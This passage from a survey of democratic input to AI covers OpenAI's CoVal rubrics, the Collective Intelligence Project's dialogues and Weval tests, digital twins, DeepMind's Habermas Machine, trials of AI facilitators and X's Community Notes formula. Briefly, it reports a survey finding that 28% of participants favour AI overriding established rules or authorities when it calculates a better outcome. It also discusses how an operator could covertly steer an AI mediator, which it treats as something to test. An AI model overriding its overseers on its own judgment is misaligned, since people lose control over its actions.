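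One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. One participant's criterion was that the model should present arguments for and against, so that users could reach their own conclusions. Another criterion was thorough information about positives and negatives. A language model, with human review, merged overlapping criteria like these into one that calls for "thorough pros and cons". The short rubric for this prompt has three other criteria, including one against implying that poorer people are lazy. A response that meets three of the four scores 75%.

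The full rubrics keep conflicting criteria and weigh them. If *n* people rated a criterion and their average rating, on a scale from −10 to 10, was *r*, a response that meets it gains

$$r \times n^{1/4}$$

points before the total is rescaled. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. One that a single participant wrote and rated 10 is also worth 10 points, although nobody else saw it. This is generous to people who notice something the others missed, and equally generous to people with strange demands.

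Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics on 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part before. The response with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs. This difference is expected because averaging removes much of the disagreement between people, and no single score can match two people who want opposite things.

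The short rubrics also remove disagreement, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these rubrics often reflect the dominant views among participants. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another criterion was to include the relevant Islamic context. The short rubric mentions neither. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that any single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus". OpenAI has suggested that it could one day offer several sets of defaults. This would help with disagreements about tone and emphasis, but not with disputes over what a model should do to third parties, because one person's settings would also affect their neighbours.

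CoVal is a way to measure models, and its rubrics do not bind OpenAI. The company released the data for other researchers to study and stressed that the rubrics represent participants' views, not its own.

### Who takes part in Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) launched Global Dialogues, a series of worldwide consultations, at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to CIP's *Global Dialogues*, the organization recruits participants through Prolific, which supplies people for online studies, and runs the discussions with the platform Remesh. Sessions last 15 to 60 minutes. CIP reports holding six dialogues in 2025 with over 10,000 participants from more than 70 countries.

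In these dialogues, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28% thought that AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, pointed to another result at an event recorded in OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* (2025): in country after country, people's trust in chatbots was about 30 percentage points higher than their trust in the companies that made them.

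The Collective Intelligence Project calls its dialogues "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. They may well be better than the alternatives, but the alternatives are poor. A 2026 dialogue about AI and democracy had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. Even if those 16 were a random sample, the margin of error for a country would be about 25 percentage points. If 60% of the participants from Kenya supported a proposal, for example, the true figure for the country could easily be 40%.

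The worldwide totals have a much smaller margin of error, about 3 points, but that margin applies only to a random sample, and people who sign up for paid online studies are not one. CIP uses stratified sampling, recruiting set numbers from different groups so that none is badly underrepresented. This can correct a shortage of older people, for example, but it still leaves out those who never go online. Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that online recruits were unusually optimistic about AI, so the true figure for trusting AI over politicians may be lower than 58%.

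The wording also matters. A participant who thinks poorly of AI but even worse of her local council could agree that AI would make better decisions. She could also believe that AI would decide better and still not want it to. Asking whether AI should take over a particular decision, such as where to build a clinic, might get a very different answer.

Translation also makes the results less certain, because a word such as "authority" may suggest the police in one language and expertise in another. CIP can afford to hold discussions often because it uses AI to translate and help facilitate them. It should have native speakers check the questions, since an error in one language could look like a cultural difference.

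CIP also says that the dialogues produce considered judgements after people encounter trade-offs and disagreement. An hour may be enough for this on a narrow question, but 15 minutes probably is not. Tang described the aim as scaling up what had worked in Taiwan with about 450 people to 5,000 people around the world in the same hour, but adding participants does not give each person more time to think.

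### Turning priorities into tests

Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that the organisation uses the dialogues as "ground truth for model evaluations". This makes sense for questions about what people want, but a test of medical or legal accuracy needs a different standard because a popular answer can be wrong.

Weval, CIP's system for building tests of AI models, covers both kinds of question. In one project, CIP set out to define political bias in the US. It reasoned that no definition written by experts would satisfy all sides, so it brought together about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives. They identified shared principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The process then produced 400 prompts for testing a model and 107 criteria for judging its answers. CIP reports over 70% consensus across the political groups on what counts as bias.

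A principle becomes a test once someone pairs it with a question and a description of a good answer. To test neutrality, for instance, someone might ask models about gun control and look for answers that describe each side's case in terms its supporters would accept. A grader would check each model's answers against criteria like this one, and the model's score would depend on how often its answers met them.

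The two principles will sometimes conflict. If the evidence on a disputed question strongly favours one party, a truthful answer may look partisan and a balanced one may mislead. Participants can endorse both without deciding which should take priority, leaving that decision to whoever writes the criterion. Participants should therefore also approve the finished criteria, with examples of answers that pass and fail.

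Grading is another weak point. Paying people to mark hundreds of open-ended answers is expensive, so developers often use an AI model instead. CIP itself has warned that individual AI judges are fragile and prone to bias, and it recommends using several different models and checking their results. Even if conservatives and liberals both support a criterion, an AI grader could apply it in a way that neither group intended.

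Other Weval tests start from local or professional knowledge. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, CIP and civil society groups asked chatbots practical questions about voting. Most gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local details. In India, the organisation SimPPL tested advice on maternal and reproductive health in three languages, using questions reviewed by 20 medical professionals. These tests are not really public consultations, but they may do more immediate good than an opinion survey, because wrong advice about a pregnancy can quickly harm someone.

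The largest project of this kind is Samiksha, which the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) launched in India with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays workers across the country for small data tasks. It contains more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations, covering health, farming, education and law. *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an example in a mixture of Hindi and English, in which a woman whose husband sometimes hits her asks how she can be safe without sending him to jail. A good answer has to handle the mixed language, take account of Indian law and respect her wishes, and a test in formal English would miss most of these demands.

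### Evidence that anyone acted

CIP says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used its findings to "stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas". It also says that Weval gave the governments of India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka independent assessments to use in oversight and procurement. These claims are plausible, but an organisation can use such findings and still do what it had already planned. CIP does not name any contract that a government refused because of a Weval score.

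Outside sources confirm CIP's relationships with AI companies more than its effects on their models. At the event with Tang, an OpenAI employee described CIP as a collaborator on its work on democratic inputs, and Tyna Eloundou, who had led the grant programme, chaired the discussion. Neither is evidence that OpenAI changed a model because of Global Dialogues. The clearest documented changes are still small. OpenAI reworded its rule on political content, and in 2024 Anthropic added a disability principle to Claude's constitution.

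Other researchers are also sceptical. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that developers have clearly explored democratic approaches to alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. This is a brief verdict in a broad survey, based on public evidence, so it could have missed changes that companies made quietly. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) more specifically criticises such projects for giving participants input but no power over the final model. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that organisations can pick the input they like while keeping control of the agenda.

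Companies could answer these critics fairly easily. Before a consultation, they could publish which decisions are open and how much support would change them. Afterwards, they could list every popular request, what they decided and why. OpenAI did part of this when it explained its refusal on political targeting, which is more than the partners of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) have done in public. CIP's new test of free expression, published in October 2026 with input from 2,200 people in the US, the UK and India, would be a good candidate for such a commitment.

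### AI stand-ins for people

Consultations take time and money, so some researchers want AI models to answer as people would. Such a model, called a *digital twin*, imitates the views of a particular person or group. In December 2025, CIP released its Digital Twin Evaluation Framework, which uses Global Dialogues data to test whether models reproduce, distort or erase the views of different demographic groups. CIP's annual review describes the method but gives no scores.

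Other research gives reason to doubt models' imitations of people. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models with answers to the World Values Survey and found that the models matched public opinion in only a few countries. Changing the language of the prompt also shifted the models' answers considerably. *TwinVoice* (2025) tested how well models imitate individuals and found that GPT-5-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4 fell well short of human performance. Both models copied a person's style well but did not keep that person's opinions stable. Newer models may do better.

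*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) is based on the European Social Survey, and its title summarizes its finding. This pattern can be hard to notice from totals alone. Suppose 60% of a country's people support a policy, and three kinds of twin answer for them.

| How the twins answer | Support they report | People they represent correctly |
|---|---|---|
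| Everyone's twin gives the majority view | 100% | 60% |
| Each twin says yes at random, 60% of the time | 60% | 52% |
| Each twin knows its own person's view | 60% | 100% |

The random twins get the national total right but misrepresent nearly half the population, since they match only 52% of people (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). They might satisfy a pollster who needs only the total, but should not satisfy a citizen whose twin votes for her. CIP's framework compares models with groups, so a model could do well on it and still be wrong about most of the individuals in each group.

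CIP nonetheless expects AI systems to act for people, and wants *fiduciary* rules that would require them to serve those people's interests as a lawyer must serve a client's. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and explores delegating deliberation itself to AI representatives.

The main argument for such delegates is speed. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes much faster. They imagine democratic agents that negotiate limits on infrastructure in real time. During a heatwave, for example, residents' delegates might have an hour to agree on how to share scarce electricity with a data centre.

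Edelman and colleagues argue that delegates would need more than a list of preferences, because a list does not record reasons. Suppose a woman ranks air conditioning above fast Internet because she is looking after her elderly father. A delegate that knows this reason can accept a power cut on a day when he is in hospital, whereas one that knows only the ranking would refuse. The researchers call representations that include such reasons "thick models of value", and acknowledge that these are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

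Some objections would remain even with better models of individuals. If thousands of delegates run on the same AI model, they share its blind spots, and whoever trains that model could influence all of them at once. People may also form their views partly by arguing with others, which a delegate cannot do for them. Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions changed frequently, so a delegate might keep defending a view that the person it represents had dropped.

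*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) raises related worries about privacy, manipulation and citizens losing their political skills. It instead proposes building twins of political parties from their public records. In a test with data from the Swiss parliament, the resulting statements reflected more diversity than the parties' own communications, but mainly on the left and in the centre. The paper concludes that twins should support political representation and not replace it.

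This seems right for now. Delegates might reasonably make small, reversible decisions that lapse unless people confirm them, or alert people to decisions that need their attention. Delegates would do little for the consultations described here, because slow answers were not the main obstacle. OpenAI knew that many participants wanted more tailored political content, and it turned them down for reasons a faster survey would not have changed.

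## The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for group discussion

The Habermas Machine is a system of language models that helps a small group write a statement its members can accept. A team at Google DeepMind built it and tested it on British participants in 2023. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports the results. Unlike a digital twin, which answers in a person's place, the system needs people to write their own opinions and judge the result. It also drafts the shared text, whereas Polis leaves someone else to write one from a list of popular statements.

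The researchers named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Participants in the study had about 15 minutes per question.

### From five opinions to one statement

Most groups had five members. Each member first wrote a private paragraph, averaging 65 words, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model used all the paragraphs to draft 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, much smaller model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Tessler and colleagues call this a simulated election because no member has voted yet.

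The system ran the simulated election several times, and the members ranked the winning drafts. Each round had four, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the data. The same voting rule then picked one statement based on the members' actual rankings. Each member wrote a private criticism of it, the system drafted new statements in response, and the group ranked those too. Finally, members chose between the best original statement and the best revised one. Professionals call this approach *caucus mediation*, because the mediator deals with each person separately before proposing something to the whole group.

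The predicting model learned from earlier participants' rankings. It gives each statement a score *r* for each person, and the researchers fitted the scores so that the chance of a person preferring statement *a* to statement *b* is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the researchers removed parts of the system to see what mattered, the simulated election used to choose between drafts contributed most to winning people's approval, more than the quality of the drafting.

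### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

The system combines rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that can handle cycles. Suppose seven people rank three statements about the voting age:

- A: keep it at 18 and teach more politics in schools.
- B: lower it to 16 for local elections only.
- C: lower it to 16 for all elections.

Three people rank the statements A, B, C. Two rank them B, C, A. The last two rank them C, A, B, perhaps because they think different ages for different elections would be confusing. A beats B by 5 votes to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so every statement loses to one of the others.

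The Schulze method compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winning side in its weakest victory. A beats B and B beats C with five votes each, so A has a chain to C with a strength of 5. C's strongest chain to A is its direct victory, with a strength of 4. A therefore ranks above C.

| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain back | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
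| A and B | A beats B: 5 | B beats C, C beats A: 4 | A |
| A and C | A beats B, B beats C: 5 | C beats A: 4 | A |
| B and C | B beats C: 5 | C beats A, A beats B: 4 | B |

A wins, because the rule in effect disregards the narrowest victory in the cycle. (The example has seven people because a three-way cycle among five always leaves a tie for first place.)

The researchers chose the Schulze method, a voting rule that keeps near-duplicate statements from splitting the vote. Suppose four of the seven people want a lower voting age and three don't, and the model drafts two almost identical statements for lowering it. If everyone votes only for a favourite, the four supporters may split 2–2 and lose to the other three. Under the Schulze method, each version beats the opposing statement 4–3, so one of them wins. This matters when a single model writes all 16 drafts, because some may be nearly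 identical.

The Schulze method still breaks Arrow's condition about third options. Without B in the example, C beats A by 4 votes to 3 and wins. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model drafts B, which gives the model some of the power of a chair who sets the agenda.

### A contest with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people, including those who supplied training data. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for its greater length (126 words on average, against 105).

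The machine modestly outperformed amateur mediators, and professional mediators might have done better. Tessler and colleagues put more emphasis on its speed, since it needed seconds and the humans needed several minutes.

Another 155 people, from outside the groups, judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. The article's one-page summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. The judges did think the machine's statements looked less like the writer's own opinion, but that is a narrower finding than fairness.

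The researchers tested the round of criticism with three more cohorts, totaling 1,692 people in 349 groups. Participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether this was merely because they had worked on it, the researchers asked another 245 people to write criticisms and then rank statements from two versions of the machine. Only one version had received the criticisms, and its statements still ranked higher.

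### Less division, by a small amount

Before and after the discussions, participants rated how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured *group agreement* as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average across the three cohorts, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five such groups. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

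Agreement did not change among 372 people who rated each other's written opinions without a mediator. These people did not talk to each other either, so the result shows that mediation did more than reading opinions, but not how it compares with conversation. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the private mediation may explain more of the convergence than the AI does.

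To measure the weight of minority views, the researchers used a program that turns a text into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. For each question they drew a line from a "disagree" statement to an "agree" statement and located every text along it. If the minority's opinions lie on average at *m* and the majority's at *M*, the minority's weight *w* in a group statement at position *s* is roughly the value that solves

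$$s = w\,m + (1-w)\,M$$

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. On a scale with the minority's view at 0 and the majority's at 100, the typical statement moved from 71 before revision to 64 after, so the minority's weight rose from 0.29, in line with its share of the group, to 0.36. The scale is rough, because a text's position on it explained only 41% of the variation in its author's own rating.

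Dissenters gained influence over the text, but the majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%. If a vote follows, these shifts in opinion matter more than influence over the text.

### The test with a representative sample

Volunteers from an online research platform may differ from the public, so the researchers also had the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for citizens' assemblies, choose 200 people to match the UK population by traits such as age, gender, ethnicity and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. The researchers call this a virtual citizens' assembly, though participants heard no expert evidence. Approval of the statements was about as high as before, and group agreement rose again. On five of the nine questions, opinion moved in the same direction across groups.

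| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not move at all. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, which could be chance.

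Tessler and colleagues checked whether slanted statements had caused these shifts and found no significant link. Their measure records which side a statement leans to, so it could miss a one-sided choice of arguments. The study also had no comparable group that discussed the nine questions in another way, so it cannot rule out that some people changed their minds simply because they had spent time thinking.

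### What agreement on a text is worth

People can endorse the same statement for different reasons. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) accepts the experimental result but calls it "underdetermined". Participants may have taken in each other's perspectives, or the model may just have found wording that everyone could tolerate. The paper suggests testing whether people who agree about the reasons also agree about the policy.

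The participants' answers give some support to the less flattering explanation. They reported no change of view in 60.3% of cases, and in 66.6% they said the group's statement expressed their view better than their original paragraph did. Both must therefore be true in at least 27% of cases. In those cases, the machine apparently helped people express an opinion they already held, which is useful but isn't deliberation.

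Philosophers have objected to the aim of reaching consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised around it. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can be modest, since it covers whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation. A statement could report agreement on one point and disagreement on another, leaving the disagreement to a vote. That would be a good use of the machine, but its makers trained it to maximise endorsement, and the experiments don't show how well it would describe a disagreement.

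A group's statement also commits nobody to anything. Participants who endorsed a higher minimum wage did not have to pay it, and no official was waiting for their answer. Tessler and colleagues say that the system should not produce binding policy on its own, and they ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the stakes were real. A participant who understood the system could misstate her opinion to pull the result her way. Tessler and colleagues' example of successful consultation is the reform of kidney allocation in the United States, which took 20 years. A faster mediator might have shortened the process, but the patients' views mattered because they went into the algorithm that decided who received a kidney.

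The machine does not check facts. If all five members believe the same false claim, the claim may well appear in their statement, and the simulated election will favour it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the paper on the Democracy Levels scale, notes that the system only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. The researchers respond that real uses should include expert testimony, and suggest that an AI assistant could explain the subject using material vetted by the organisers. This would probably help, but it would give more influence to the people who choose the material.

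Participants also never question each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democracy. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may build less trust and empathy, but note that it protects people from social pressure. Participants almost never felt pushed towards a view, and often said they had learned about other people's views. The trade-off seems acceptable for drafting a party platform, but less attractive for neighbours in a long dispute, who have to deal with each other after the text is finished.

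The experiments had at most five participants at a time. With 1,000 people, nobody could easily check whether a group statement reflected opinions they actually held. Tessler and colleagues propose splitting such a group into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten and finally combining the clusters. People could inspect the statement at every level. But if a bare majority prevailed each time, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 out of 1,000, could determine the result. Random seating would make this very unlikely. *Habermolt* points out that participants would still have to read, write and come back, so a faster mediator does not reduce the effort of taking part.

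### Trials of other AI facilitators

Later trials have tested other AI systems on other tasks, so they don't replicate the 2024 experiment. Several measure whether facilitation improves a group's decision, which approval ratings cannot show.

Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups that had to choose the best city for an imaginary sporting event. The relevant facts were divided among the members, so each group needed to pool them. An AI facilitator drew more information out of the least active members, but neither the AI nor human facilitators significantly improved the final choice.

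A newer trial, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), had a better result. On their own, 32.6% of groups picked the correct candidate, compared with 56.5% (26 of 46) with each of two kinds of AI help. Because the samples were small, the odds of a correct decision may have been anywhere from 1.15 to more than 6 times as high with AI help. A better facilitator, an easier task or chance could explain why this trial succeeded where Alsobay's did not.

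AI can also contribute arguments to a discussion instead of summarising it. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomised trials in which, during ten-minute discussions of AI in healthcare, a bot raised points nobody had mentioned. The bot widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI facilitators in a trial where 879 people, in groups of three, divided $7,200 of real money among charities. The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus or make participation more equal, and they measurably steered the discussions. Participants still preferred having one, which suggests that satisfaction is a poor test of a mediator.

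De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026), in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, held workshops with 35 people from campaign groups and other civic organisations in Europe. One of the participants' main concerns was that policymakers must be able to see how a group reached its conclusion. One of the resulting tools, BCause, turns a meeting transcript into a map of the arguments, whereas the Habermas Machine produces a single paragraph. A group can adopt a paragraph as a resolution more easily than a map, but the map shows the reasons behind the group's conclusion.

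### A mediator that could also steer

The operator of an AI mediator chooses its model, training data and goal. How much influence this gives the operator depends partly on how well AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford released the preprint in June 2026 and revised it in November. Christopher Summerfield, who supervised the study, had also helped supervise the work on the Habermas Machine.

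An AI that tried to persuade people about British policy moved their opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an AI that chatted about something neutral. It moved opinions 6 points more than either professional canvassers or elite competitive debaters did, though its lead over the debaters fell to 4 points after they had practised against it. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 7 pence, compared with 21 pence for the AI.

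The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims had similar effects, and people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

These figures do not carry over directly to the Habermas Machine, which tries to represent a group and writes statements too short to contain dozens of claims. But a mediator has advantages over a canvasser, because it receives everyone's opinion before it writes, it predicts which wording each person will accept, and people expect it to be neutral. If four of the 16 drafts would win nearly equal approval, an operator could have the system always pick the one closest to the operator's own position, and the members would see only a statement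 they liked.

The 2024 tests could not settle this, because they looked for accidental bias in a system meant to be balanced. Researchers should secretly instruct some mediators to favour one side, then measure how far opinions move and whether anyone notices. The persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a group may vote within minutes of reading a statement, before any effect has faded.

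Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants how the system predicts they will rank the drafts, so that they can correct its mistakes. Organisers should also publish the drafts that lost and run the same opinions through a second company's model. Even a small model may be able to steer people. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that researchers have fine-tuned very small models to persuade as well as huge ones. If small models can also mediate well, a town council could run its own. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and operate a mediator. An electoral commission would be a better choice than a party to the dispute, but if it rented the model, the supplier could still influence the result.

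## Community Notes, where a public rule decides what is shown

Community Notes is a system on the social network X in which volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A published formula uses the ratings to decide which notes to show, and the software then shows them to everyone who sees the post, without needing an official's approval. In contrast, people's endorsements of statements from the Habermas Machine did not trigger any action.

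Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot on Twitter (now X). Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

### Who can write and rate

Under the entry rules in Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes* (2022), contributors needed a verified phone number, six months on the platform and no recent violations of Twitter's rules. Newcomers can only rate notes at first. Their "Rating Impact" score starts at zero and rises when their ratings match the status a note eventually receives, and they can start writing notes when it reaches five. Contributors who repeatedly write unhelpful notes can temporarily lose the ability to write. The system keeps out careless raters but also rewards people for predicting the consensus.

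Raters mark a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings", which only contributors can see, and the public sees a note only if its status becomes Helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system, reports that a note effectively needs 10 ratings to become Helpful and 5 to become Not Helpful. X recalculates the status as ratings come in, so a note can later lose its Helpful status and disappear from public view.

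### How the formula works

Twitter's first rule accepted a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, which a large group with a single outlook could achieve without anyone else. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It uses *matrix factorisation*, a technique that explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note. The predicted rating that rater *u* gives note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, is

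$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is a global mean, *iᵤ* measures how lenient the rater is, and *iₙ* measures how helpful the note is. The last two numbers are viewpoint factors, one for the rater and one for the note. Their product raises the prediction if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The software looks for the factors that best reproduce the ratings, without being given any information about anyone's politics. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, negative factors correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters.

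The decision to show a note depends on *iₙ*, the note term. Suppose 80 right-leaning raters with a factor of 1 and 20 left-leaning raters with a factor of −1 rate two notes. The global mean is 0.3 and no rater is unusually lenient.

| | Helpful, 80 right-leaning raters | Helpful, 20 left-leaning raters | Helpful overall | Note's viewpoint factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.425 | 0.225 |
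| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

Note A wins an ordinary vote, but the model gives it a note term of only 0.225 and a viewpoint factor of 0.425. Combined with the global mean of 0.3, these reproduce its ratings of 0.95 from the right (0.3 + 0.225 + 0.425) and 0.10 from the left (0.3 + 0.225 − 0.425). Note B needs no viewpoint factor, so all of its support above the global mean goes into the note term. With the 2022 threshold of 0.40 for the note term, X would show B and leave A marked as needing more ratings.

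The example leaves out a second device, which matters when only one side has rated a note. The software picks the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{r_{un}} (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2 + i_n^2 + \mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

The first part is the prediction error, and the rest penalises large numbers. The penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the penalty on the viewpoint factors. Suppose only right-leaning raters have seen a note, and all of them call it helpful. Their ratings exceed the global mean by 0.7, and any split of that 0.7 between the note term and the viewpoint factor fits equally well. Putting everything into the note term gives a penalty of 0.15 × 0.7² = 0.074. The smallest penalty, 0.012, comes from a note term of 0.12 and a viewpoint factor of 0.58. The note therefore scores 0.12, far below the threshold. If left-leaning raters then also call it helpful,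 a large viewpoint factor predicts their ratings badly, so the note term rises.

In 2022 a note became Not Helpful at −0.08 or below, and a note between that and the Helpful threshold still needed more ratings. X has since revised the system. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison of notes across languages, reports that X now uses five algorithms, including a Core model for places such as the United States and others for places where the programme is new. The 2022 thresholds therefore illustrate how the rule works, and the current ones are in the code that X publishes.

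This is bridging, like the group-aware consensus score in Polis, but it places people on a continuous scale instead of sorting them into groups, so a note can't lose its status because an algorithm has split one group into two. The weakness is that the 2022 model had only one scale. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, so leaving it out was sensible. However, a dispute between two religious communities, for example, might have little to do with left and right. The formula would then treat most of their disagreement as noise, and the larger community's ratings could decide whether a note is shown.

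### What a displayed note does

A high note term shows agreement across viewpoints, but people on both sides can agree on something false. The evidence that notes are accurate is good but narrow. Allen and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97% of the notes they examined about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Health claims often have an authoritative source to check against, so the figure may not hold for election rumours.

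Twitter tested whether notes changed people's minds by showing some survey respondents a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, notes selected by the new formula made respondents 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule. But Twitter used that survey to choose the formula, which tends to exaggerate the chosen formula's effect. In a second survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

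Twitter also ran a randomised test during ordinary use, in which people who saw a note on a post were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost it. Later estimates from outside the company are larger. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that reposts fall by 46% after a note appears, and a team led by Yuwei Chuai estimated that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. These later studies did not assign notes at random, so their results depend on a good estimate of how far the posts would have spread without a note.

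A note can only affect reposts made after it appears. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports two estimates of the average delay before a note appears on X, 26 hours and 65.7 hours. If 80% of a post's reposts happen before its note appears, a note that cuts the remaining reposts by 46% prevents only about 9% of the total.

### Notes that never appear, and notes that vanish

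*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. Only 10% (43,782) became visible, and 30.2% of those later disappeared, so about 7% of all the notes appeared and stayed.

A low rate is not necessarily a fault, because some notes are wrong and others duplicate a better one. One reason good notes fail is that too few people rate them. In June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, 54% of the notes still waiting for a status had fewer than 10 ratings. More raters would help with those notes, but not with notes on which raters disagree along political lines.

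The notes that vanished were more often on posts about health or politics and on posts by influential authors. They were also more often on posts by left-leaning authors than right-leaning ones. Chuai and colleagues compared ratings from before and after each note became visible. The number of ratings jumped, and the new ones split by viewpoint. People who usually agreed with the note's writer supported it, and people who usually disagreed voted it down, probably because displaying a note brings it to the attention of the post author's followers.

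Some of these removals may correct mistakes, since ten ratings are weak evidence of broad agreement and the next hundred may show that it never existed. But Chuai and colleagues' simulations suggest that polarised ratings after a note is displayed contribute substantially to removals, so the system often shows no note on the subjects where people most need a correction.

Organised groups can exploit this. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a false post about Jacqueline Kennedy whose note reached Helpful status about three hours after the post. The account that published the post then asked its Telegram channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note had lost its Helpful status. Many notes lose that status without a campaign, so the timing does not prove that the subscribers caused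 the change. However, reporters found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another.

Blocking a note is easier than forcing one through, because a note needs approval from both sides and fails if either withholds it. The Decoder cites research in which bad raters who made up 5 to 20% of all raters could suppress the notes they targeted. To guard against bad raters, the 2022 system compared each person's early ratings with the provisional results and ignored anyone who matched less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar test for writers, this removed roughly half of all raters. However, a patient group can rate easy notes honestly and save its dishonest ratings for the few notes it cares about.

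### AI writers, human raters

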